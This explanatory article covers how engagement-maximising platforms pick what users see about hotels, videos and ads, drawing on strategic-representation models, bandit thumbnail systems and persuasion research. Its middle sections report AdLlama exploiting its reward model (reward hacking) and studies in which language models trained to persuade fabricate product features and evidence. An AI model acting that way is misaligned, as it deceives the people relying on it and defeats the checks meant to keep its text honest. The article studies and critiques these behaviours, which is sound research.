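# How engagement-maximising platforms choose what users see about each item, and what users gain or lose

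## Items, representations and the conflict between platform and user

A booking website may hold several hundred facts about a hotel but have room for only three in its search listing, so the company, or more often its software, has to choose which to show. Most online platforms face some version of this problem. A shop shows a few of a product's specifications, and a video site shows one still from an hour of footage. Users decide whether to click or buy largely based on what they see. Researchers in machine learning and economics study how platforms that earn money from clicks and purchases make this selection, and how it affects the people who rely on it.

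Expedia Group's *Lodging Amenity IDs and Descriptions*, a reference list for software developers, has many hundreds of entries covering the property, the room and the rate plan. They include "Balcony" and "View - Ocean", but also "No windows", "Noise disclaimer" and "Partially open bathroom". Suppose a room has a balcony, an ocean view, free breakfast and a noise disclaimer. A listing with three slots can show the first three and contain nothing false, but a light sleeper who books because of it will regret the booking.

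An *item* is anything a user may accept or decline on a platform, such as a hotel, a video or a book. An *attribute* is one feature of an item, such as the balcony, and an item is the set of its attributes. The *representation* is what the platform shows of the item before the user decides, such as a few attributes, an image or a line of text. A representation is *truthful* if it shows only attributes the item really has, even if it leaves others out, so the listing above is truthful. *Engagement* is the behaviour the platform maximises, such as clicks, purchases or watch time; in the formal model it is the share of items the user accepts. *User welfare* is how well off the user is by her own true valuations, and clicking a great deal can lower it.

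Treating a hotel as a set of attributes is an old idea in economics. In 1966, Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people's preferences concern the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves (reprinted as Lancaster (1976), *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*). On this view, a guest wants quiet, a bed and something to look at, and a hotel room supplies these in fixed proportions.

Lancaster also assumed that every consumer sees the same characteristics in the same good. Several earlier critics had objected that what buyers perceive in a product can differ from what is physically there, because advertising and word of mouth also shape perception. Wierenga (1984) took up this objection in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, a study of how Dutch households choose vegetables. The study kept Lancaster's model but added a separate step for perception, which is the step a platform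 affects when it chooses how to represent an item.

*Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022), which gave the subject its present form, adopts Lancaster's attributes but simplifies them by recording only whether an attribute is present, not how much of it there is. It also adds a complication by assigning value to the whole set of attributes, so a balcony and an ocean view may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. An item is *worthwhile* to a user if its full set of attributes has positive value for her.

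### Which items to show, and how to show each one

A platform decides which items to show the user and how to present each of them, and these two decisions are easy to confuse.

The choice of items is the more familiar topic, since it covers search rankings and recommendations. In the model of *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), a consumer already knows product B and can buy product A only if she comes across it on the platform, which earns a commission on A and nothing on B. The platform controls what she encounters in her search and uses this to maximise the chance that she chooses A.

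Even after a platform has decided which ten hotels to show and in what order, it still has to choose a photograph and three attributes for each one, and a different choice can produce different bookings. *Decongestion by Representation* (Nahum, Noti and colleagues, 2023), a study of marketplaces where too many people want the same few properties, describes its subject as "not what to show to users, but how".

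Users can work around a poor ranking more easily than a missing attribute. A user who suspects the ranking can scroll further or try another site to find a hotel that the platform placed low. But if the platform leaves out a hotel's noise disclaimer, nothing on the screen shows her that it is missing. She could often find it in the full description, but only after clicking on the hotel, which is all the platform needs if it is maximising clicks.

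Hotels are only one example. Nair and colleagues mention videos presented through a few key frames and films presented through selected reviews. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) adds other cases, including some in which the user is not a shopper. A ride-hailing company decides how much to tell a driver about a trip, such as its expected duration, before the driver accepts or declines it. A freelancing site decides how much of a worker's track record a client sees before hiring. An online shop can show a detailed quality grade for each product or put products of different quality under one label. In each case the platform has information relevant to the user's decision and benefits if the user says yes.

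### Why some selection is unavoidable, and how the truth can mislead

Nahum and colleagues give three reasons why platforms cannot show users everything. Screens are small, people have limited attention and patience, and any design, however complete, makes some information easier to reach than the rest by putting it first or printing it larger. The economist Herbert Simon made the point about attention before the web existed, writing in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon*, 2015). If a page lists all three hundred attributes of a hotel, the reader will take in the first dozen, so whoever ordered the list has still chosen which ones she reads.

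Platforms select what to show users about each item, and they need not have a bad motive for doing so. Booking.com's *(HAC) Hotel Amenity Codes (OTA 2014B)* lists well over two hundred codes for what a property can offer and singles out eighteen as "top" amenities for hotels because they are popular with guests. These include swimming pools, bars and saunas, and a hotel that provides them can receive a better score for its page. Selecting by popularity is a sensible way to shorten a long list, but it favours features that attract guests and leaves out drawbacks such as street noise.

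European consumer law recognises that a selection of true facts can mislead. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, treats a commercial practice as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about matters such as a product's main characteristics, "even if the information is factually correct", and is likely to lead her to a purchase decision she would not otherwise have made. Under a separate article, a trader also misleads by omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change her decision. That article makes allowance for media with limited space or time, and for whatever the trader has done to supply the information elsewhere. The allowance is reasonable but leaves a difficulty,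 because the limited space on a phone screen explains why a listing shows only three attributes but not why it shows those three.

Leaving out some of an item's attributes can make it look worse than it is. In their model, Nahum and colleagues assume that every attribute either adds value or makes no difference, and that the user counts only the attributes she sees. They point out that under these assumptions no representation can make an item seem better than it is, though it can still send a user to the wrong hotel by underselling the right one more. A platform can oversell an item only if some of its attributes lower its value, either alone or in combination, such as a balcony above a late-night bar. The Expedia list includes many attributes that could have this effect. The more an item mixes good attributes with bad ones, the more a platform can misrepresent it while showing only true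 information.

Users also cannot tell an attribute the platform withheld from one the hotel lacks, as Nair and colleagues stress. If a listing shows three attributes and parking is not among them, the hotel may have no parking, or the platform may have chosen to show the balcony instead.

### Correct decisions and positive decisions

Nair and colleagues argue that the interests of platform and user differ because the user seeks *correct* choices, while the platform benefits from *positive* ones. A choice is correct if the user accepts a worthwhile item or declines one that is not, and positive if the user accepts the item, whether or not it is worthwhile.

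Suppose a platform shows a user ten hotels, four of which are worthwhile to her. If she accepts those four and declines the other six, she makes ten correct decisions and the platform gets four acceptances. If the representations lead her to accept all ten, the platform gets ten acceptances and she makes only four correct decisions. Both sides gain when she accepts a good hotel, so a platform that maximises engagement can look helpful much of the time. They conflict only over the six bad hotels, which she would like to decline and the platform would like her to accept.

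This description simplifies the interests of both the user and the platform. Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes alike, so missing a slightly pleasant hotel counts as much as spending a fortnight in a dreadful one, whereas a full measure of user welfare would weigh them differently. A real company also cares about more than acceptances, because users who keep regretting their bookings may leave for a competitor, as Nair and colleagues acknowledge. How strongly that threat restrains a platform depends on whether users can trace their regret to the listing, and someone who slept badly may well blame the hotel.

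### Who moves first

If the platform anticipates how the user will decide when it chooses representations, and the user anticipates how the platform will choose, the outcome depends on who has to commit first. Game theorists usually model this as a leader-follower game, or *Stackelberg game*, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm fixes its output and its rivals then choose theirs. The leader commits to a course of action, and the follower observes it and picks the reply that suits the follower best. The leader anticipates this and picks the course whose best reply leaves the leader best off. For this to work, the follower must be able to see what the leader has done, and the leader must not be able to reverse it.

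Machine learning took up the idea to deal with people who game automated decisions. A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past examples, that sorts cases into accept and reject. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. Studies have found that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might want to use the number of books to predict how well an applicant will do. Once parents learn this, they can buy books nobody will read, and the number stops being a useful predictor.

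Hardt and colleagues turn the story into a leader-follower game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may alter his features before Jury judges him. Contestant loses something by altering them, so he does it only if acceptance is worth the loss. Jury's score depends on classifying people correctly according to their original features.

An invented example shows what Jury gains by thinking ahead. Suppose children from homes with at least fifty books do well, and a place at the school is worth slightly more to any family than the price of thirty extra books. If the school requires fifty books, every family with twenty or more can buy its way in. If it requires eighty, only families that started with fifty or more will find it worthwhile to meet the requirement, so the school admits the children it wanted. But families that honestly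 qualified with fifty or more books, but fewer than eighty, have to buy books they have no use for, and Jury's score does not include that expense. Most later research also aims at accuracy rather than welfare, as *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) notes. The leader-follower structure has also lasted. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) still uses it while aiming to make the people in the game behave more realistically.

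Nair and colleagues reverse the roles in strategic classification, where an institution learns a rule and people game it. In their setting, called strategic representation, the user has the rule and the platform games it.

| | Strategic classification | Strategic representation |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | An institution, which publishes a classifier | The user, who settles on a way of choosing |
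| Who replies | The person facing the classifier | The platform that presents the items |
| What the reply changes | The person's own features | Which of an item's attributes the user sees |
| What limits the reply | The cost of changing features | The attributes must be real, and their number must fit the display |
| What the first mover wants | Correct classifications | Correct decisions |
| What the replier wants | Acceptance | Acceptance |

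The user is the leader in the sense that she has habits to which the platform responds, even though she looks like the weaker party. She has a *choice rule*, a fixed policy for which representations she accepts, which she can base on experience, such as whether the hotels she has stayed in were worth it. The platform watches what she clicks, works out the rule and adjusts what it shows much faster than she changes her habits. This model fits best where a platform tailors its listings to each person. Where everyone sees the same photograph, the platform is responding to the habits of many users, so one user's change of policy will have little effect on what it shows.

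In the economics literature on persuasion, to which *Less Rational, More Transparent* belongs, the platform usually moves first, rather than the user. It decides how it will disclose what it knows, and the user then updates her beliefs based on what she sees and acts on them. Nair and colleagues point out that this approach requires both parties to know how common each sort of item is, and the platform to know what the user values. In their own model, the user has only a record of past items and how they turned out, and the platform needs to know only her choice rule.

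The swap also changes what kind of manipulation is possible. A family can buy books it did not have, whereas a truthful platform cannot give a hotel an ocean view. But the platform can leave out the noise disclaimer without spending anything, and it can choose what to omit separately for each item and user. Its choice depends on what the user wants. If she will book any room with a balcony, the platform will show the balcony for every hotel that has one, and the other slots hardly matter. If she insists on seeing both a balcony and soundproofing, the platform will show both for a hotel that has them, but no truthful listing will persuade her to book a hotel with only the balcony.

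## How platforms find the representation that draws the most engagement

A platform can find the representation that makes people accept an item without knowing why it works. It can try several, count the clicks and favour the one that gets the most. Large companies now do this automatically, both with pictures taken from the item and with text written by a language model. The pictures are truthful almost by default, since every frame of a video is part of the video. A language model can write false things about an item, and training it to persuade readers can teach it to do so.

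### Trying out pictures

Suppose a video site has several stills from the same video and wants to know which draws the most clicks. It could show each still to an equal share of users for a week, then keep the winner, but most of that week's audience would see a still that draws fewer clicks. Statisticians call this the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and does not know which pays best. Each coin the gambler puts into an unproven machine helps show how well it pays, but probably loses money.

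*Thompson sampling*, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, is a popular way to divide the coins. For each still, the algorithm keeps a curve showing how plausible each possible click rate is. The curve is a Beta distribution, which covers rates between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. A site that knows nothing about a still can start with Beta(1, 1), which treats all click rates as equally likely. This starting curve is the *prior*. Each time a user opens the page, the algorithm does three things:

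1. It draws one click rate at random from each still's curve.
2. It displays the still with the highest draw.
3. It adds 1 to that still's α if the user clicks, or 1 to its β if she does not.

After n displays and y clicks, the Beta(α, β) prior for the click rate θ becomes Beta(α + y, β + n − y). This update follows exactly from Bayes' rule. The prior is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and the chance of y clicks in n displays is proportional to θ^y × (1−θ)^(n−y). Their product is proportional to the Beta(α + y, β + n − y) density.

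In an invented example, two frames, A and B, both start at Beta(1, 1). Users then click on A in 3 of 10 displays and on B in 0 of 2.

| Record so far | Curve for A | Curve for B | Chance of showing B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No displays yet | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% |
| A: 3 clicks in 10; B: 0 in 2 | Beta(4, 8) | Beta(1, 3) | 33% |
| The same, then B gets a click | Beta(4, 8) | Beta(2, 3) | 59% |
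| The same, but B gets no click | Beta(4, 8) | Beta(1, 4) | 24% |
| Much later, A: 30 in 100; B: 5 in 50 | Beta(31, 71) | Beta(6, 46) | under 1% |

After the first twelve displays, A has the higher average, and an algorithm that always picked the current leader would show A again. But B has been shown only twice, which is too little to judge it by, so Thompson sampling gives it a one-in-three chance of being shown next. A single click then makes B more likely to be shown than A. By the last row, the evidence against B is strong, and the algorithm has almost stopped showing it.

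Thompson sampling also avoids wasting displays on options it can already rule out. In a three-option example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it picks the current leader 82% of the time and an option whose performance is still uncertain 18% of the time. It almost never picks the third, because the data show that option to be worse.

### Thumbnails for billions of videos

*Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google applied this method to a major short-video platform. Many people upload short videos without choosing a thumbnail, and the platform used to show a frame from the middle of the video. The new system cuts each video into equal segments, discards blurred or badly compressed frames and scores the rest with an image model. Google trained the model to distinguish successful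 creator-chosen thumbnails from random frames that looked quite different, so the score reflects what drew engagement in the past. After safety checks, the highest-scoring frame from each segment becomes a candidate, which leaves fewer than ten candidates per video.

Thompson sampling then chooses among the candidate frames. A display counts as a success if it leads to a proper visit or sustained playback, and as a failure if the user ignores the video or skips it at once. Google preferred this method to a well-known alternative that always shows the frame with the highest score, including a bonus for uncertainty. Click data arrives late, so during a surge in traffic the alternative would show everyone the same frame until new data came in. Thompson sampling makes random draws, which keep spreading the displays across frames in the meantime.

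The system picks a frame only after the recommender has ranked the videos, so it controls how a video is shown but not which videos are shown. This order also lets the system measure the response to a frame separately from the effect of the ranking.

Google tested the system by randomly assigning users to see either the bandit's choice or the old middle frame. After the test had run for weeks, Han and colleagues compared the two groups over the latest seven days. With the bandit, "satisfied" click-through was 1.72% higher and "satisfied engagement" was 3.23% higher (95% confidence interval 3.10% to 3.36%). The gains grew during the test as the system learned, and grew again when Google extended it to all users and data came in faster.

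Almost all the benefit came from watching how users responded to each frame. When Google displayed the candidates at random, all of which had passed the quality filter, satisfied click-through was 0.86% lower than with the video's middle frame. Improving the image model to choose a better fixed frame added less than a tenth of a percent to any metric.

At launch, every candidate frame started with a Beta(1, 1) prior. Google later replaced this with priors based on the image model's scores. It grouped frames by score, took each group's past success rate μ, and set α = μN and β = (1 − μ)N, where N is the number of imaginary past displays the prior counts as. With μ = 0.2 and N = 10, a new frame would start at Beta(2, 8). The new priors, together with a change that gave recent responses more weight, raised satisfied click-through by another 0.11%, mainly on new uploads.

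Google's "satisfied" metrics combine prolonged watch time with positive interactions such as likes and saves. They are better than raw clicks because a frame scores poorly if it tricks people into opening a video they abandon at once. But Google has not published the formula, and people can watch for a long time without being glad they did. None of the four metrics that Han and colleagues report measures whether a frame gives a fair idea of its video. For example, a frame showing the only explosion in a dull ten-minute clip is real footage, but it gives a poor idea of the rest.

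### A different picture for each viewer

Google's system learns one set of curves per video and applies it to everyone. Netflix had started the same way with artwork for films and series, looking for the single image of each title that would get the most plays from the largest share of members. In a 2017 text, reposted on Prototypr as *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, the company asked whether it could instead find the best image for each member, one that highlighted the aspects of a title relevant to that person. For *Stranger Things*, several images each made up more than 5% of the displays.

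The method is a *contextual bandit*, which takes into account who is looking. Netflix's slides for the software conference QCon (2018) list the member, the device and the page as context. The system chooses an image, observes a reward and updates its predictions for similar contexts. In the simplest version in the slides, called *epsilon-greedy*, the system shows a random image with a small probability ε and otherwise shows the one it predicts will do best for that member. The random displays matter because the system learns only about images it has shown. If a member ignores a picture of the villain, that doesn't reveal whether she would have pressed play on a picture of the couple.

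Personalisation makes the images more useful but also more able to mislead. In QCon's *Artwork Personalization @Netflix*, Netflix's engineers described artwork as visual "evidence" of why a title might suit a member. If a war film contains two minutes of romance, a system that maximises plays may show the kiss to people who like love stories and a tank to everyone else. Both images come from the film, but people who chose it for the romance may well regret watching it. According to Marketing Magazine's version of Netflix's text, *Artwork personalisation at Netflix*, the company wanted every image in the pool to be engaging, informative and representative of the title, to avoid clickbait. This safeguard depends on the people who choose the pool, because the bandit selects for plays, whether or not an image is representative.

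More recent systems can also generate the pictures they choose from. *Dynamic Product Image Generation and Recommendation at Scale for Personalized E-commerce* (2024) combines an image generator with contextual bandits to produce eye-catching product pictures for advertising campaigns. Because generated pictures aren't simply taken from the item, a platform can't assume they represent it truthfully.

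### Training a model to write what people click

A bandit needs a short list of options, and there are too many possible sentences about a hotel to try each one. Meta instead trained one model to predict which ad text people will click, then used its predictions to train a second model to write ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting language model, AdLlama, which suggests variations on an advertiser's own text.

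Facebook advertisers had long tested several wordings of the same advertisement with the same picture and target audience. From these tests, Meta got about seven million pairs of texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner. It then trained a *reward model* to give each text a score r, so that the probability of text 1 beating text 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

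Meta next used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. AdLlama's objective was the reward score minus two penalties, one for drifting too far from the model it started as and one for length, because it tended to write longer and longer advertisements. The scores kept rising with more training, but the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. AdLlama had started to exploit errors in the reward model, a failure known as *reward hacking*. Jiang and colleagues monitored the text with a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare samples. They then chose a version from before the text got worse.

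In a ten-week test in early 2024, the company randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). They also created 18.5% more variations of their advertisements, but not more advertisements. Training with a reward model that was right only 57% of the time was therefore enough to produce text that users clicked more.

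Meta trained on clicks because purchases, which it would have preferred, are too rare to give a clear signal. Jiang and colleagues report no measure of whether the ad text became more or less accurate. Each advertiser had to select a suggestion before Facebook would run it, so someone who knows the product can catch a false claim, but that person also gains if the claim is persuasive.

### Generated text that did not learn from clicks

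*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports field experiments at a large cross-border online retailer that generated text using language models without this kind of training. The experiments tested seven uses of the models on real customers and products between September 2023 and June 2024. Three of these uses changed the representation of items or offers.

In the largest test of product pages, nearly 4.8 million shoppers saw pages either as they were or with an AI-written description added. The added descriptions raised sales per shopper by 2.1% and cut the share of orders returned by 3.9%. On English-language pages, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original descriptions had fewer than fifty words, and did not detectably change for the others. The platform and its users both seem to have gained, because many products had almost no text and the additions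 told shoppers more about them. But returns are an imperfect measure of whether shoppers were satisfied, since many people keep a disappointing product rather than bother to send it back.

The retailer also used AI to write messages for shoppers' phones, replacing about two thousand standard messages with about 2.7 million variants. Clicks rose by 3.1%, even though only about 40% of shoppers in the AI group received AI-written messages. The effect on sales was too small to distinguish from zero.

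In the third test, the company had a language model rewrite the titles of products it advertised on Google. It randomly assigned 1.2 million products to get a new title or keep the seller's original. Advertisements with new titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks. Clicks per view fell by only about 3%, so most of the loss came from Google showing the advertisements less often. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model, which nobody had tuned for advertising, left out keywords that shoppers search for, and that Google's system may also have penalised AI-written titles. Fluent text does not draw clicks by itself, so a company that wants more clicks has a strong incentive to train its model on them, as Meta did.

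### When training for persuasion produces false claims

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what this incentive does to truthfulness. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two texts, and another language model played an audience of twenty characters who chose between them. One training method taught the writer to imitate the text that the majority preferred. A second, called *text feedback*, also taught it to predict what the audience members thought of both texts.

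A separate model then checked the sales pitches for claims that would probably count as deceptive under American consumer law, and the campaign statements and posts for numbers absent from the source. El and Zou call such numbers disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests won | Flagged texts, before and after |
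|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Some of the changes clearly violate truthfulness. After text-feedback training, a pitch for a watch case advertised "soft and flexible silicone", a material the product description never mentions. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78. In the terms used for listings, the model showed attributes that the item lacks or that its input gave no basis for.

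The headline figures make the effect look stronger than it is. The paper's abstract sets a 6.3% sales gain beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise means that deceptive pitches went from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's total, and the checker's results for the untrained model varied by more than that between runs. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is much larger than the checker's variation, but it occurred in Qwen, while Llama's disinformation fell. When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with basic demographic profiles, deceptive sales claims and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

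The simulated audience also differs from real customers. Its sample biographies include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and none of its members could look up a product or return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish invented claims. In their one test with human readers, which used Llama's sales pitches, people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. Only 38 people made those choices, so the result is less certain than 925 independent votes would be. It supports the finding that training on a simulated audience can make text more appealing to people, but the test didn't measure whether they would have bought the product. Researchers have studied purchases elsewhere, using chat assistants that promote sponsored books to real shoppers.

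### Can penalties keep a persuasive model honest?

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger increase in false claims. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence, which makes false claims easier to identify. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade the juror, played by another model rather than a human, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

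Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised a juror's estimated probability of guilt from 10% to 59%. After a hundred training steps, it raised it from 10% to 96%. Over the same training, its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more than the untrained ones when Wei and colleagues had them persuade a buyer to view a house with five known features, a task similar to writing a property listing.

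The training reward did not distinguish between lying and logical argument. Across 8,800 simulated trials, false information, misrepresentation and logical argument were all among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training accepted more of them than earlier versions did, and more still when answering as the prosecutor.

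This makes the most obvious remedies unreliable. Telling the model which tactics were acceptable and first training it on honest examples reduced bad tactics initially, but much of the improvement disappeared once the model was trained for persuasion again. Teaching it to detect fabrications made it almost perfect at detecting them but hardly changed how often it used bad tactics.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of eleven bad tactics that appeared in a trial, and after two hundred training steps the two models used them about 55% less. But persuasiveness improved by only about 27%, whereas training without penalties had improved the smaller model's by three-quarters. The best compromise combined penalties with clear guidance and honest examples from a stronger model. It cut bad tactics by 72% in the smaller model and 60% in the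 larger, while persuasiveness rose by 31% and 48%, respectively.

These reductions were mostly in tactics that pressured the juror, while distortions of the facts were harder to remove. The same model acted as juror, imposed the penalties and judged the final results, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to write in ways that this model does not flag.

A platform that holds a full list of a hotel's attributes could use a similar penalty to stop a model from inventing a sea view. The penalty would do less to prevent omissions, because the eleven tactics have no separate entry for leaving out true but inconvenient evidence, and the prosecutor's job was to choose what to present from the list.

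## What happens to users who take the representation at face value

Nair and colleagues use their model of strategic representation to measure how much a platform can mislead users without lying. A user who trusts what she sees can be wrong almost every time, and can do much worse than one who ignores the listing.

### The model

Let E be the set of all attributes an item could have, such as every entry in a booking site's amenity list. An item x is a subset of E. Items reach the user one at a time, each drawn independently from a distribution D, which describes how common each kind of item is.

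The user's value function v assigns a number to every full item x. If v(x) is positive, the item is worthwhile and its label y is +1. Otherwise y is −1. Since v depends on the whole item, knowing part of it may not be enough to tell whether it is worthwhile. In a workshop version of the paper, Nair and colleagues give the example of a platform that mentions a hotel's balcony but not whether there is a view.

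The user decides without seeing x. She sees a representation z, which has to meet two conditions:

- It is truthful, so z ⊆ x.
- Its size is within the display limits, so k1 ≤ |z| ≤ k2.

Nair and colleagues assume that circumstances such as screen size fix both limits. The user's choice rule h assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (decline) to every representation she might see.

The game then has three steps:

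1. The user, who has a record of past items and whether each was worthwhile, commits to a choice rule h.
2. The platform observes h and settles on a representation for every possible item. The model writes this as φ_h(x), with the subscript showing that it depends on her rule.
3. An item arrives from D, the platform shows φ_h(x), and the user accepts or declines as h dictates.

The payoffs are probabilities over the random item:

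User: Pr[h(φ_h(x)) = y]

Platform: Pr[h(φ_h(x)) = +1]

The user's payoff is thus her share of correct decisions, and the platform's is its share of positive ones.

### The platform's best response

Once the user has committed to a rule, the platform checks whether each item has a permitted subset that her rule accepts, and shows that subset if it exists. If there is none, she will decline the item whatever the platform shows, so it can show any permitted subset. If there are several, the choice among them doesn't affect either payoff, because she accepts the item in every case.

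The user therefore accepts an item if at least one permitted representation of it passes her rule. This favours the platform heavily when items have many attributes. If the platform shows three of a hotel's thirty attributes, it can choose from 4,060 selections and needs only one that she would accept.

In their conference slides, Nair and colleagues present one item with nine attributes, including food, wine, a sunrise and a shrine, to a "foodie" and a "tourist". Each sees the truthful selection of attributes most likely to win that person over.

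### The naive user and the benevolent platform

The naive user treats the representation as the whole item. She wrongly assumes, for example, that a hotel has nothing beyond what its listing shows. She knows her own tastes perfectly, and because the representation z is itself a set of attributes, she can apply her value function to it directly. She accepts the item if v(z) is positive and declines it otherwise.

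Nair and colleagues call a platform *benevolent* if it shows users, whenever it can, a representation that leads them to the correct decision. They state as a lemma that a user's best policy on such a platform is to take representations at face value.

The benevolent platform serves a naive user as well as any truthful platform could. If some permitted subset of an item has the same sign as the whole, so that it looks good if the item is good and bad if the item is bad, the platform shows that subset and she decides correctly. If no such subset exists, she will get the item wrong whatever a truthful platform shows her. If every item has such a subset, she is correct 100% of the time.

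Without that last condition, the lemma can fail. Suppose the display has room for only one attribute, and every hotel has both a balcony and an ocean view, which the user values only in combination. Either attribute looks worthless by itself, so the naive user declines every hotel when accepting every one would have been right, even though the platform is trying to help. The proof shows that a benevolent platform does its best for a naive user, but not that being naive is always the user's best response to such a platform.

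### A user who is wrong 98% of the time

Nair and colleagues use a small example to show how badly the naive user can do when the platform maximises engagement. There are two attributes and three kinds of item, and the platform shows exactly one attribute of each item (k1 = k2 = 1). If the items are hotels, the attributes could be a balcony and street noise. A hotel with only a balcony is worthwhile, but one with street noise is not, even if it has a balcony. The three kinds of hotel have probabilities ε/2, 1 − ε and ε/2, where ε is small (0.02 in the table).

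| Hotel | Share of hotels | Worthwhile? | Platform maximising engagement | Benevolent platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcony only | 1% | Yes | Shows balcony; she accepts, correctly | Shows balcony; she accepts, correctly |
| Balcony and street noise | 98% | No | Shows balcony; she accepts, wrongly | Shows noise; she declines, correctly |
| Street noise only | 1% | No | Shows noise; she declines, correctly | Shows noise; she declines, correctly |

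The naive user accepts when she sees a balcony and declines when she sees noise. On the platform that maximises engagement, she accepts 99% of the time and decides correctly 2% of the time. On a benevolent platform, she would accept only 1% of the time but always decide correctly. Both platforms tell the truth about every hotel and differ only in which attribute they show for the middle row.

Deliberate selection harms the naive user much more here than the lack of space does. If the platform tossed a coin to pick which attribute to show for each noisy hotel with a balcony, the naive user would judge about half of those hotels correctly and be right 51% of the time overall.

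As ε shrinks, the naive user's score falls towards zero. Nair and colleagues built the example to show how badly a naive user can do, so the 2% isn't an estimate for real websites. The harm depends on how many bad items have an attractive part that fits on the display. A second example, with five items that each have two attributes, produces a similar collapse, so the result doesn't require some items to have nothing unfavourable to leave out.

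Requiring the platform to show a minimum number of attributes, k1, can give the naive user some protection. Suppose a hotel has a balcony worth +2 to her, free breakfast worth +1, street noise worth −4 and a worn-out bed worth −5, and that these values add up. If the platform may show a single attribute, it shows the balcony and she accepts. If it must show at least three, its best choice is the balcony, the breakfast and the noise, which total −1, so she declines. Nair and colleagues accordingly find that lowering k1 can only help the platform against a naive user. But if the hotel also offered a free newspaper worth +1, the platform could show three positive attributes and she would accept. Real hotels have plenty of small perks that can fill the required slots in this way.

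### Are real people this naive?

Some people seem to take what they are shown at face value. Enke reports in *What You See Is All There Is* that a substantial fraction of participants in an experiment considered only the information in front of them and treated its average as the average of all the information.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 414 students, that measured how far people correct for selection. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. A sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show a few of them to a receiver, who then stated how likely the urn was to be red. The sender earned more the higher this guess was, whatever the true colour. Senders could not fake a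 ball, so they were in much the same position as a truthful platform.

When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of red at 82% on average. This matches Bayes' rule for a ball that nobody selected, since 45 / (45 + 10) is about 0.82. When the sender could choose one ball from fifty, an A should have raised their estimate far less, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in fifty draws more than 99% of the time. A receiver who ignored this selection entirely would still have said 82%. The average was 64%, so receivers discounted the evidence.

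Receivers did not sufficiently discount the evidence that senders chose to show them. In the treatments where senders could show one ball out of ten or fifty, receivers' guesses were 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the best guess given how senders actually behaved. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of sophisticated receivers and naive ones who take evidence at face value would produce this pattern.

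Users of a booking site have less information than these students had. Receivers knew how many balls the sender could choose from and saw all of them after every round, whereas a user may never learn what the platform left out.

Some senders also held back flattering evidence that an algorithm selecting purely for clicks would keep showing. When senders could show three balls out of fifty, 17% were what Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", showing their best balls when the urn was red but holding them back when it was yellow. They earned less as a result, averaging 51 points a round against 65 for senders who always showed their best.

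### The agnostic user

The agnostic user ignores representations. She works out what fraction of her m past items were worthwhile. If the fraction is clearly above one half, she accepts every item from then on, and if it is clearly below, she declines every item. If it is too close to one half to decide, she tosses a coin once and applies the result to every item.

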